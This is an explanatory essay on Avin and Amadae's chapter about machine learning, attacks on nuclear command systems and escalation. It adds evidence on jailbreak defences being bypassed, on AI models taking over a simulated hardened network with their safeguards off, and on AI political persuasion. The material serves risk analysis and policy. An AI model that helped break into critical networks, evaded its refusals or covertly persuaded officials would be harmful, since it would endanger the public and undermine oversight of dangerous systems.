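# Avin and Amadae on machine learning, nuclear command systems and escalation (SIPRI, 2019)

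## The chapter and the nuclear systems it is about

*Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons, computers and people* (2019) is a book chapter by Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae on how new software could raise the risk of nuclear war. Their central claim is that machine learning and autonomy can do this without controlling a weapon, by weakening the computers and people around the weapons or by helping an attacker weaken them.

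In 2019 Avin was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats that could end civilisation or the human species. Amadae taught politics at the University of Helsinki and worked on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Their chapter is the thirteenth in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), which Vincent Boulanin edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that researches conflict and arms control. Their manuscript on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, adds "as Risk Factors" after "Machine Learning" in the title and numbers the chapter 12.

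### Where the chapter came from

The volume grew out of a two-year SIPRI project, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, on how machine learning and autonomy might affect strategic stability. Boulanin uses "strategic stability" to mean that countries are confident no adversary can undermine their nuclear deterrent. The project team held regional workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo, partly because they suspected that the effects would differ by region. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm workshop on 22 and 23 May 2018 drew more than 35 academics, officials, and military and technical experts from 14 countries, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States. Most of the essays in the volume are expanded versions of talks given there.

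Avin researched global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI. He was a lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals and hostile states might exploit AI, and CSER lists the SIPRI workshop among the places he presented it. In September 2018 he led a workshop in Cambridge called "Plutonium, Silicon and Carbon", about cybersecurity risks to nuclear weapon systems in light of advances in AI. CSER noted afterwards that it might lead to a paper. Avin and Amadae thank the participants at the start of their chapter, and the workshop's name matches the chapter's title, with plutonium for the weapons, silicon for the computers and carbon for the people. The University of Cambridge lists *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* as peer-reviewed in its repository, with the February Foundation as sponsor.

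### First-order and higher-order effects

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Boulanin gives the example of telling cats from dogs in photographs. People find the difference hard to express mathematically, so engineers give the software many pictures, from which it learns to separate the two. Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out complex tasks without step-by-step human direction. Machine learning and autonomy often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. A drone can follow a route using only hand-written rules, and a learned image classifier may run only when an analyst opens a file. Whether a system uses machine learning matters for security because developers can check written rules far more thoroughly than learned behaviour. The whole volume concerns "narrow" AI, meaning programs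 that each do a bounded task such as recognising objects or translating text.

Avin and Amadae call an effect "first-order" when it comes from putting such technologies into nuclear command or into the vehicles that deliver warheads. For this they cite two articles about Russia, one on the Soviet "doomsday machine" for nuclear retaliation and one on Poseidon, an unmanned underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. Higher-order effects come from putting the technologies into the systems around command and delivery, which affect nuclear decisions less directly.

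Avin and Amadae chose the higher-order effects partly because other researchers had concentrated on the direct ones. The better reason is that machine learning is likelier to appear in systems further from the core of nuclear command, and those systems often get less protection. Governments know that the core is a target, and they have improved its security and shown some reluctance to put learning software into it.

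Other contributors to the volume partly support this. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports broad agreement in the United States that a human must decide to use a nuclear weapon, with machine learning only in a supporting role. Russia fits the pattern less well. Petr Topychkanov of SIPRI reports that the country decided in 2011 to reactivate the fully automated command systems that the Soviet Union had developed for retaliation. If his report is correct, there is still reason to worry about first-order effects as well.

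At least two other chapters in the volume also deal with indirect effects, although Boulanin's introduction presents this chapter as the exception in a volume about direct ones. Michael Horowitz and Frank Sauer, who wrote those two chapters, worry most about AI in conventional forces, where faster fighting could push a frightened state towards its nuclear weapons. Avin and Amadae add a close look at things that are not weapons: the software that processes intelligence, the tools that planners use, and the opinions of the people who run and pay for nuclear forces.

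### The systems around the weapons

NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the core systems through which leaders order and control nuclear forces. NC4ISR is a wider set that adds computers (the fourth C) and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the work of finding out what an opponent has and is doing.

Suppose military staff use a planning simulator to estimate how a war would go if an enemy struck a submarine base. No launch orders pass through the simulator, so it is not part of NC3. But the staff may base their war plans on its results, and a president who consults those plans in a crisis will be choosing among options that the simulator helped shape. Someone who tampered with the results would gain a little influence over nuclear decisions without needing access to the weapons.

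Satellites are harder to classify. Relaying a launch order is an NC3 function and sending down photographs of a missile field is reconnaissance, but a single satellite might do both. Avin and Amadae count the systems on board satellites that relay communications and images as peripheral, though they do not define the core exactly. They also include in the periphery the networks that bring news to the public and to civilian officials, since news can affect what officials decide. Their table of policy responses lists nine targets for protection, including supply chains, personnel and public opinion, and only one of the nine is NC3 by name.

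Some of these systems are entangled, meaning they serve both nuclear and conventional forces, as certain satellites, intelligence systems and logistics networks do. People often do not think of them as nuclear, so they receive less scrutiny than a missile's electronics, and an attacker may not realise that it is attacking a system nuclear forces rely on.

The chapter also uses the computer security term "attack surface" throughout, meaning all the points at which an attacker can interact with a system. Engineers normally try to keep the attack surface small by removing functions, restricting who may give which commands, limiting the channels through which data can enter, or disconnecting a machine from every network (air-gapping). Avin and Amadae extend the idea to people. They include in a nuclear-armed state's attack surface the officers who handle the weapons, the contractors who build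 and maintain them, the civilian authorities who decide whether to fund, modernise or retire them, and even arms control campaigners. Some nuclear safeguards already treat people this way. For example, if two officers must act together to arm a weapon, an attacker has to win over two insiders instead of one.

### The trusted computing base of deterrence

The periphery is so broad that Avin and Amadae need a test of which systems matter most. They take one from *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a US standard for rating how far users can trust a computer with classified information. It defines the trusted computing base as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the online glossary of NIST, the US standards agency,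 still has nearly the same wording.

For example, an office computer that holds secret files might have a policy that only people with the right clearance may open them. The part of the operating system that checks each request belongs to the base. In a well-designed system, the word processor is outside the base, because a fault in it should not expose a file.

Avin and Amadae then propose a security policy for nuclear deterrence with three conditions. Authorised people must always be able to (a) detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and (b) launch that response, while (c) unauthorised people must never be able to launch. This is the always/never requirement, under which the forces must always work on a legitimate order and never without one. The trusted computing base of deterrence therefore includes, at a minimum, every NC4ISR system whose malfunction or compromise would undermine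 (a), (b) or (c). For example, an early-warning radar that cannot detect an attack undermines (a), a relay satellite that stops transmitting when it is needed undermines (b), and a broken electronic lock on a warhead undermines (c).

The borrowed concept supports Avin and Amadae's case in a way they do not spell out. The US Department of Defense advised designers to keep the base as simple as its functions allow, and warned that confidence in it becomes harder to achieve as the code grows. A computer designer can choose a small base and arrange everything else so that its failure does not harm security. Deterrence planners cannot, because their base includes whatever matters for a, b and c, across what Avin and Amadae call a "sprawling range" of systems. Such a base would be hard to vouch for even without machine learning, and components whose learned behaviour nobody can fully inspect make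 it harder.

In other respects the concept fits less well. The 1985 standard particularly emphasized preventing the disclosure of data, which means keeping people out. Deterrence also needs the system to work on demand, and the two aims can conflict, since an extra code that stops an intruder may also stop a legitimate crew that has only minutes to act.

The three conditions, read literally, also leave out false alarms. A leader with full authority who launches because of a mistaken warning has broken none of them, although few people would say the system had worked. Avin and Amadae discuss false alarms elsewhere in the chapter, so the gap is probably in how they worded the conditions and not in their thinking. The condition about detection should require warnings to be true as well as timely.

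The outermost systems may not pass the test. A corrupted planning simulator or a flood of fake news would not, by itself, stop anyone from detecting an attack or launching a response. The words "at a minimum" leave room to include them, but the case for worrying about them has to rest on how they influence people's judgement, which the trusted computing base does not capture well.

### Two categories of risk, and the limits of the claim

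Avin and Amadae divide the dangers into two categories. The first arises when a nuclear-armed state adds machine learning to its own NC4ISR systems, which introduces weak points into the trusted computing base. For instance, an attacker can craft a picture that fools an image classifier. The second arises when attackers use machine learning and autonomy to break into nuclear systems or to run influence campaigns against people connected with those systems.

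A government can keep machine learning out of its own nuclear command systems, but doing so does not stop a rival from using machine learning to attack them. Even a state whose nuclear computers run only old, hand-written code has to reckon with automated attacks.

Avin and Amadae write that both categories amplify threats that already existed. During the cold war, states were looking for flaws in each other's nuclear information systems and trying to sway each other's resolve. Machine learning changes the cost, speed and scale of such work, and the attacker's chance of staying hidden. They expect the effect to be substantial enough to make some previously infeasible attacks feasible.

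Avin and Amadae also concede that it is not always easy to chart a path from a breach of a peripheral system to an unauthorised launch, or to describe how an adversary would interfere with an authorised one. They answer that a patient and well-funded adversary can explore these systems. That is a fair reason to investigate, but it gives little indication of how likely such an adversary is to succeed.

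Avin and Amadae give no probabilities of their own. They cite a 2013 paper by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler for an estimate of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and add that the likelihood of nuclear war remains very uncertain. Much of the information they would need to put a figure on their own argument is secret, so they illustrate the threat with two invented scenarios in which "country A" attacks "country B". Boulanin reports in the volume's conclusion that its contributors regarded their discussion as necessarily speculative, because AI is hard to predict and militaries publish little about their plans for it. When Avin and Amadae call the effect "substantial", they are reasoning from what machine learning does to an attacker's costs, without a measurement of the effect on nuclear risk. This reasoning supports a claim about the direction of the change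 in risk much better than a claim about its size.

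## How machine learning could open nuclear systems to attack

### Autonomy against ordinary security practice

Large programs contain mistakes because developers cannot foresee everything their code might do. Some mistakes let an outsider take control of a computer or stop it working, and Avin and Amadae assume that a patient, well-funded adversary can often find them. Developers test software before release, and for some critical code they can prove mathematically that certain kinds of flaw are absent. They also keep the attack surface small by limiting functions, inputs and connections.

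Autonomy makes it difficult to secure a system by limiting its functions and connections. An autonomous system needs many functions, and it needs data from many places, often over a network. Suppose an intelligence agency wants software that watches foreign missile bases and decides for itself where to point each satellite. The software has to take in images, weather reports and orbits, and it has to be able to send commands. Removing most of those connections, the usual first step in securing a system, would stop it from doing its job. Avin and Amadae write that the usual practices "may not be viable" where the aim is complex behaviour, such as human-like perception.

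A trained image classifier can run on a computer with no network connection if an analyst carries the pictures to it. This isolation keeps intruders off the machine, but it does not protect against an opponent who can influence what is in the pictures. Opponents can normally do this when the pictures show their own territory.

### Learned behaviour and adversarial examples

With hand-written rules, a developer can read the conditions under which a program raises an alarm and check whether they are right. With machine learning, the developer writes and tests the learning algorithm, but the resulting behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training, few of which can be interpreted on their own. The developer can still count the model's errors on test cases, which gives a fair idea of how it will perform on similar inputs but much less idea of how it will perform on inputs designed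 by an enemy.

Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), which Avin and Amadae cite, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. An ordinary error rate is an average over inputs that nobody chose for their difficulty, so a classifier that is right on 99 of 100 ordinary photographs may still be wrong on nearly every photograph an attacker has prepared.

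In 2019 Avin and Amadae wrote that several years of heavy research had produced no robust solution to adversarial examples. That is still broadly true, although defences have improved. Developers can make image classifiers harder to fool by including such examples in the training data, but this usually makes the classifiers somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

Language models have a related weakness, because users can word a request so that the model does something its developer meant it to refuse. Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against such attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI reports better results for its own GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set seeking forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent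 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can block a suspicious account. The figure also comes from a chatbot, not a model that analyses radar signals or satellite images. Even so, a security policy that something must never happen requires protection that is much closer to certain.

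Avin and Amadae expect some pressure to deploy insecure systems anyway, mostly at the periphery, because the new capabilities are attractive. But they do not consider the better-protected core safe. They cite 2018 reports by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Both organisations found weaknesses in US military systems, including networked components that nuclear forces need. Avin and Amadae add that security will become harder to maintain as digital equipment replaces analogue equipment, so the core's advantage may shrink.

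The argument about the periphery is right about access, since an attacker will usually find it easier to get into a logistics network than a launch system. But the attacker also gains less there, unless the breach opens a way into more central systems or changes what leaders believe.

### Security as a matter of cost

The dangers described so far come from a state's own choices. Attackers can also use machine learning, and the danger they pose depends on the resources an attack requires.

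Avin and Amadae start from the premise that no computer system is perfectly secure. Security measures make attacks harder, or riskier for the attacker, until they are impractical under most expected conditions. If a machine is disconnected from every network, for example, an attacker has to reach it physically. In a few narrow areas, an attack can require astronomical resources, such as the computing power needed to break good encryption. Nobody can guarantee that level of security for all the computers and people around a nuclear force. If machine learning makes attacks easier, an "effectively secure" system could therefore become "effectively insecure" without any change to the system itself.

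An attack is worthwhile when pV > C + qR, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of succeeding, C is the cost in money and staff, q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and R is the harm from retaliation. Avin and Amadae do not use this inequality themselves. Machine learning might raise p and lower C and q. Whether that makes an attack worthwhile depends on how far pV was below C + qR to begin with. A small fall in C could expose a target that was almost worth attacking, but even a large fall might not be enough if the gap was wide.

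The effect also depends on who the attacker is. A major nuclear power can already spend years on one important target, so cheaper attacks would mostly let it cover more targets at once. A poorer state might gain its first realistic chance of attacking such a target. For either attacker, qR could easily exceed C because the victim has nuclear weapons.

### A search for weaknesses across country B's systems

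In one of Avin and Amadae's two hypothetical scenarios, country A wants a reliable way to monitor, degrade or disrupt many important components of country B's NC4ISR systems.

A begins by finding out which hardware and software B uses and how B's networks are connected. This is traditional intelligence work, with sources among contractors, in procurement offices and on military bases. Machine learning lets A search large volumes of trade, budget and logistics records for the few that reveal what B installed and where. The main gains are that A can search more records and spend less on staff. A may also try to supply parts to B's military, but whether it succeeds depends much more on its position in industry than on its software.

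A then looks for flaws in the products on its list. It might have the source code that programmers wrote, only the compiled version that machines run, or only a way to send inputs to the system and observe its outputs. Automation speeds up the work in each case. Programmers tend to repeat certain mistakes, and software can learn to recognise them. Security researchers had already automated much of the trial-and-error testing of inputs by 2019.

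Finally, A has to use the flaws without B noticing or being able to prove who was responsible. At this stage A mostly gains deniability, which it might get by acting through poorly protected computers in a third country. Automation would help coordinate them, and machine learning could help make their traffic look ordinary.

None of this is an entirely new capability, but Avin and Amadae expect it to lower the financial cost that A perceives or A's fear of retaliation.

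### Measured evidence on AI hacking

Some measurements now bear on the claim about cost. The most striking come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports tests of three OpenAI models in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI wanted to know whether a model could find a way through a network whose builders had not planted a route.

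The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. The models had to gain administrative control of the computers in the company's research division (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI gave them no guidance beyond that objective. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

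According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

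Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe what the public versions will do. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in a real organisation.

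Other conditions may have lowered the results. AISI noted that the model might perform better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering it. It also noted that few organisations still run everything on their own premises, as the fictional company does. This objection may be weaker for military networks, which have more reason to avoid commercial cloud services.

These results strongly support one part of the cost premise. Work that would otherwise require skilled specialists now costs a few hundred dollars in computing, at least under favourable conditions. But the models started with access to the network, which country A would have to obtain. Nobody was trying to catch them either, so the test does not show whether country A could plausibly deny an attack. If attackers leave nuclear systems alone mainly because they fear retaliation, the expense AISI measured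 matters less than the risk of being identified.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, includes results on real software and hardware. Its FrontierCyber tests have four levels of difficulty.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The gains were large on easier targets, but there were none at the top level, which fits the emphasis on peripheral systems. Relying on the top level to stay out of reach would be rash, though. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability partly by the ability to attack many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, and AISI believes its results support that rating for both Astra models.

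Reports of actual attacks are consistent with the claim that machine learning amplifies old threats. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, with attackers working faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. The agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

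Defenders can use the same tools. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). But his colleague Dave Chismon had argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Nuclear forces probably gain less from rapid repairs than software companies do, because a military has to retest a critical system after changing it.

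### A campaign to influence country B's people

In the other hypothetical case, country A tries to sway opinion rather than attack computers. It may want to reduce the money and talent available for country B's nuclear forces, or to make B less likely to respond to an ambiguous or threatening situation with a nuclear attack.

A first decides whom to influence, such as elected officials who vote on budgets, senior officers who write plans for escalation, or young people considering a career in the nuclear forces. It then works out which beliefs guide their decisions, where those beliefs come from, and which ones an outsider could change. Avin and Amadae think the best opportunities arise where many people are online or where free discussion is valued, which would make democracies more exposed. Machine learning helps mainly by letting A build profiles of many people from their public statements,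 group memberships and browsing habits.

A runs the campaign by sending out advertisements, news stories or direct messages, measuring the response and adjusting. Automation makes each round faster and lets A write a different message for each person at little extra cost. A might tell cautious people about past nuclear accidents, show people who favour small government what the weapons cost, and send possible recruits other job offers. Avin and Amadae expected forged videos of real people to work best on communities already inclined to believe the message, and in 2019 they doubted that experts could reliably detect such videos.

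Later experiments show that conversations with AI can change political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied voters before national elections. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

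These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but they only partly support the scenario. Avin and Amadae particularly emphasize tailoring messages to individuals, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that this added less than one point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered much more, raising its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. The participants had also agreed to take part and gave the chatbot their attention, whereas a covert campaign would first have to get people's attention.

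Neither the hacking tests nor the persuasion experiments involved nuclear systems or the people who run them. This limits the persuasion results more, because a defence ministry's network has a good deal in common with a company's, while a general who has spent decades on nuclear planning is not much like the average survey participant. The persuasion experiments are a better guide to how AI might influence elections, where a shift of a few points can decide a close race, than to how it might influence a handful of senior officers.

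The scenario also may not describe an increase in nuclear risk. If B became less likely to answer an ambiguous warning with nuclear weapons, a false alarm would be less likely to start a war. Avin and Amadae want states to allow more time for such decisions. They could reply that caution a state has chosen openly differs from caution an enemy has secretly encouraged. A would know about the change, or believe it did, and might make threats or launch an attack it would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

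That is a good reply, but it means the campaign would reduce one danger while increasing another, and Avin and Amadae do not say which effect would be larger. By calling the scenario "nuclear-capability-retarding", they treat harm to B's deterrent as the harm that matters. They would need to argue for that choice to convince a reader who cares mainly about whether anyone uses nuclear weapons.

Most of the messages in the scenario could be true. Nuclear accidents have happened, the weapons are expensive, and other employers want the same recruits. Arms control campaigners make the first two points openly, and Avin and Amadae count those campaigners as part of the attack surface. Read charitably, this means that a foreign state might try to use campaigners, as it might use officers and contractors. But their table lists "expose" and "restrict" among the responses to attacks on public opinion,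 and a government that disliked its critics could apply both to honest opposition.

A's campaign is objectionable because a foreign state is secretly behind it, and because of any forgery it uses. Avin and Amadae could have drawn the line at those two features, which would clearly exclude a citizen who sends the same accident reports to the same legislator.

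## How a breach or an error could lead to nuclear escalation

Breaking into a military network or misleading an official can start a nuclear war only if somebody then makes a dangerous decision. Avin and Amadae briefly describe four ways this could happen. An attacker might hit a nuclear system by mistake, a state might make threats without knowing that its forces no longer work, a frightened state might strike first, or outsiders might upset a balance between two nuclear powers. Most of the evidence for and against these scenarios comes from other researchers.

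### Attacks on entangled systems

Suppose countries A and B are fighting a conventional war, and A disables a satellite that relays orders to B's warships. The satellite is entangled, meaning it also relays orders to B's nuclear missile submarines. A may not know this, or may assume B will realise that the warships were the target. B starts losing contact with part of its nuclear force and has to decide why. If it concludes that A is preparing a nuclear attack, it may put its nuclear weapons on alert or even use them. Researchers call this inadvertent escalation because nobody planned for the conventional war to turn nuclear. Entangled systems are less secure, which makes this kind of escalation more likely.

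Avin and Amadae draw here on the nuclear security expert James Acton. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, quotes Acton's argument that both sides in a US war with China or Russia could have strong incentives to attack the other's dual-use command systems, simply to win the conventional fight. These attacks could severely degrade one or both sides' nuclear command over the course of the war. Avin and Amadae emphasize an attacker's ignorance or miscalculation, but neither is necessary for Acton's argument. An attacker might know exactly what a satellite does and still attack it for its conventional value.

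B could also escalate without misreading the attack. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, lists three fears that could push B towards escalation: that A is preparing for nuclear war, that B will soon be unable to use its nuclear forces, and that B is losing its chance to destroy A's nuclear forces before A launches them. A call from A's leader might correct a misunderstanding about A's intentions, but it would not restore the satellite.

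### Displayed weapons and hidden intrusions

Nuclear deterrence depends on showing an opponent what would happen if it attacked, whereas cyber operations depend on secrecy, because a state that discovers an intruder can repair the weakness. Avin and Amadae infer two opposite dangers from this. If a state does not know that an opponent has impaired its forces, it may recklessly make threats that it cannot carry out. If it suspects an intrusion and overestimates how serious it is, it may strike first while it thinks it still can.

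Lindsay, a political scientist who shared unpublished material with Avin and Amadae, explains why the secrecy is dangerous. If state A has secretly disabled state B's launch system, A cannot reveal this to make B back down, because B would then fix the system. A therefore becomes more confident while B, unaware, remains as confident as before. Lindsay calls this the "cyber commitment problem".

In a simple bargaining model, two countries, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A thinks it would win a war with probability p_A, and B thinks A would win with probability p_B. They expect the fighting itself to do damage worth c_A to A and c_B to B. A will accept no less than p_A − c_A of the territory, and B will give up no more than p_B + c_B. Both can accept a peaceful division only if p_A − p_B ≤ c_A + c_B.

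If both put A's chances at 0.5 and expect costs of 0.2, A will accept anything above 0.3 and B will give up anything below 0.7, so they can agree on any division between the two. If a hidden intrusion by A then raises p_A to 0.9 and, because A expects less retaliation, lowers c_A to 0.1, A will want at least 0.8 while B still offers at most 0.7. No division then satisfies both, even though each country understands its own interests.

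These numbers are only an illustration, and the expected harm from a nuclear war would normally far exceed the value of any territory. The room for agreement would disappear only if A thought it had removed most of the danger of retaliation, and B thought its own weapons would make A stop early. This is close to Avin and Amadae's case of a state that does not know its forces are impaired. Lindsay adds that the attacker's confidence matters as much as the victim's.

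Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, most of which involve some confusion or error. He considers the commitment problem the most dangerous because even clear-thinking leaders could fall into it. He writes that all 21 are very unlikely, and that disarming a well-protected nuclear power through its computers would be extremely difficult.

Another item on his list resembles Avin and Amadae's case of the frightened state. State B finds state A's spying software in its nuclear network and cannot tell whether A meant only to watch or also to disable something. A might even have been checking that B's deterrent worked, which would normally be reassuring. In a crisis, though, B could easily assume that A intended sabotage.

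### More countries able to interfere

Avin and Amadae also worry that cyberattacks could let many more countries interfere in nuclear relationships that developed between two opponents. Offensive cyber capabilities take much less money and talent to build than a credible nuclear deterrent, and they face less international regulation. If country C disrupted B's warning network during a crisis between A and B, for example, B would probably suspect A.

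Lindsay gives good reasons to expect few such attacks on nuclear command. The attacker would need long reconnaissance, detailed knowledge of the systems, and rehearsals. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare, and Lindsay expects the command system of a working nuclear force to be harder to attack. He thinks the most likely attackers are states that already have nuclear weapons, because an attacker would want some protection in case the victim found out.

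The AISI tests weaken part of this argument, since AI models can now do some of the skilled work for a few hundred dollars. They do not affect the point about protection, because a country without nuclear weapons would still take an enormous risk by tampering with the command system of a country that has them.

Outsiders can more easily cause trouble at the periphery, for example through propaganda and agitation on social media. Lindsay notes that this could make it harder for each side to assess the other during a crisis, and that victims are more likely to blame the wrong country for such low-level activity. But he worries most about a small nuclear power with weak cyber defences facing a large one with strong cyber offence, such as North Korea facing the United States. If he is right, inequality between existing rivals may matter more than the number of countries that can hack.

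### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

Researchers have no large set of past attacks on nuclear command systems to show how leaders react, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Venues included the US Naval War College, Stanford University and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise.

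Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which has a dispute with an equally strong nuclear power called "Other State". In the first crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each crisis, the teams wrote a plan and chose from 16 possible actions. The players also answered surveys about their reasons.

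The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a way to attack Other State's NC3 that would probably succeed and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some had a vulnerability, meaning Other State had the same kind of access to their NC3. The remaining teams had both or neither.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyberattack on rival's NC3, second crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
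|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30%, combined with "neither" | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30%, combined with "vulnerability only" | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9 per cent did in the second, all of them teams with an exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 29 teams, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent is only about three teams. That difference is much less reliable than the contrast between teams with and without an exploit.

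These results count against the idea that a state will strike first because it fears for its command system. Of the players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent said in the first crisis that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so in the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work. In its plans, no team linked a decision to use nuclear weapons to fear about its own vulnerability. The test was fairly demanding, because the vulnerability was severe and Other State was openly considering a first strike.

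Schneider and colleagues report that many teams responded to the vulnerability of their NC3 by giving lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons (pre-delegation) or by automating the decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. It planned to tell Other State about this policy, presumably to discourage an attack. These policies protect a state's ability to retaliate, but they also make a false alarm or a local commander's mistake more dangerous. Fear of hacking may therefore increase the risk of accidental nuclear use even if it does not lead to a deliberate first strike.

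The exploit encouraged counterforce, meaning attacks on the rival's nuclear forces or their command systems. In the second crisis, 39 of the 43 teams that wrote about counterforce in their plans included a cyberattack on NC3. Nineteen teams combined the cyberattack with other attacks, such as air strikes. Players often described hacking as less escalatory than those other attacks, partly because it was covert.

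Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. The evidence for that is mixed, because the organisers had told the teams that the exploit had a high probability of success, and a team that believed them was not necessarily overconfident. Better evidence comes from the teams without an exploit, nearly a third of which included a cyberattack on NC3 in their second plan even though nothing in their instructions suggested they could carry one out.

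This overconfidence is the attacker's, whereas Avin and Amadae worry about a victim that makes reckless threats because it does not know its forces are impaired. The game did not test that situation, because the organisers told every vulnerable team about its vulnerability.

A game also cannot reproduce the fear and responsibility of a real crisis. The teams had about three hours for both crises, nobody played Other State, and no team faced the consequences of its first plan. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. They varied access to NC3, not machine learning, so the results relate to Avin and Amadae's argument only indirectly. If machine learning lets more states obtain exploits, or think they have, the game gives some reason to expect more attacks on nuclear forces.

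### Why most cyber operations have not escalated

Other research is more reassuring. Schneider reports that researchers looked for escalation in conventional wars, other wargames, survey experiments and large collections of past cyber operations. They found that cyber operations were not associated with more violent crises and sometimes helped to calm them. Possible explanations are that the physical effects are usually limited, that people react less emotionally to hacking than to open force, and that hacking gives leaders another option short of an armed attack.

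This is a serious objection to any general claim that cyberattacks lead to war. It is less convincing for attacks on nuclear command, which, unlike stealing documents or cutting off electricity for a few hours, could threaten a state's ability to retaliate. The belief that hacking is a mild option could also be a problem, since players in the wargame gave it as one of their reasons for attacking the system their opponent most needed.

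### Which networks are most dangerous

Schneider tries to reconcile the two bodies of work by looking at how nuclear networks are built. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors and command centres, and the links between them. It may depend on a few large hubs or spread its work over many small nodes with several routes between them. It may also be separate from conventional forces or entangled with them. She expects each combination to carry a different danger.

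| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

If a nuclear network is separate from conventional systems and depends on a few hubs, an attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and how much damage it will do, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, they become attractive targets in a conventional war, and the victim may lose much of its nuclear warning or command as a side effect. With many small nodes, no single loss matters much, but a complex network shared by nuclear and conventional forces can fail in ways its operators do not expect.

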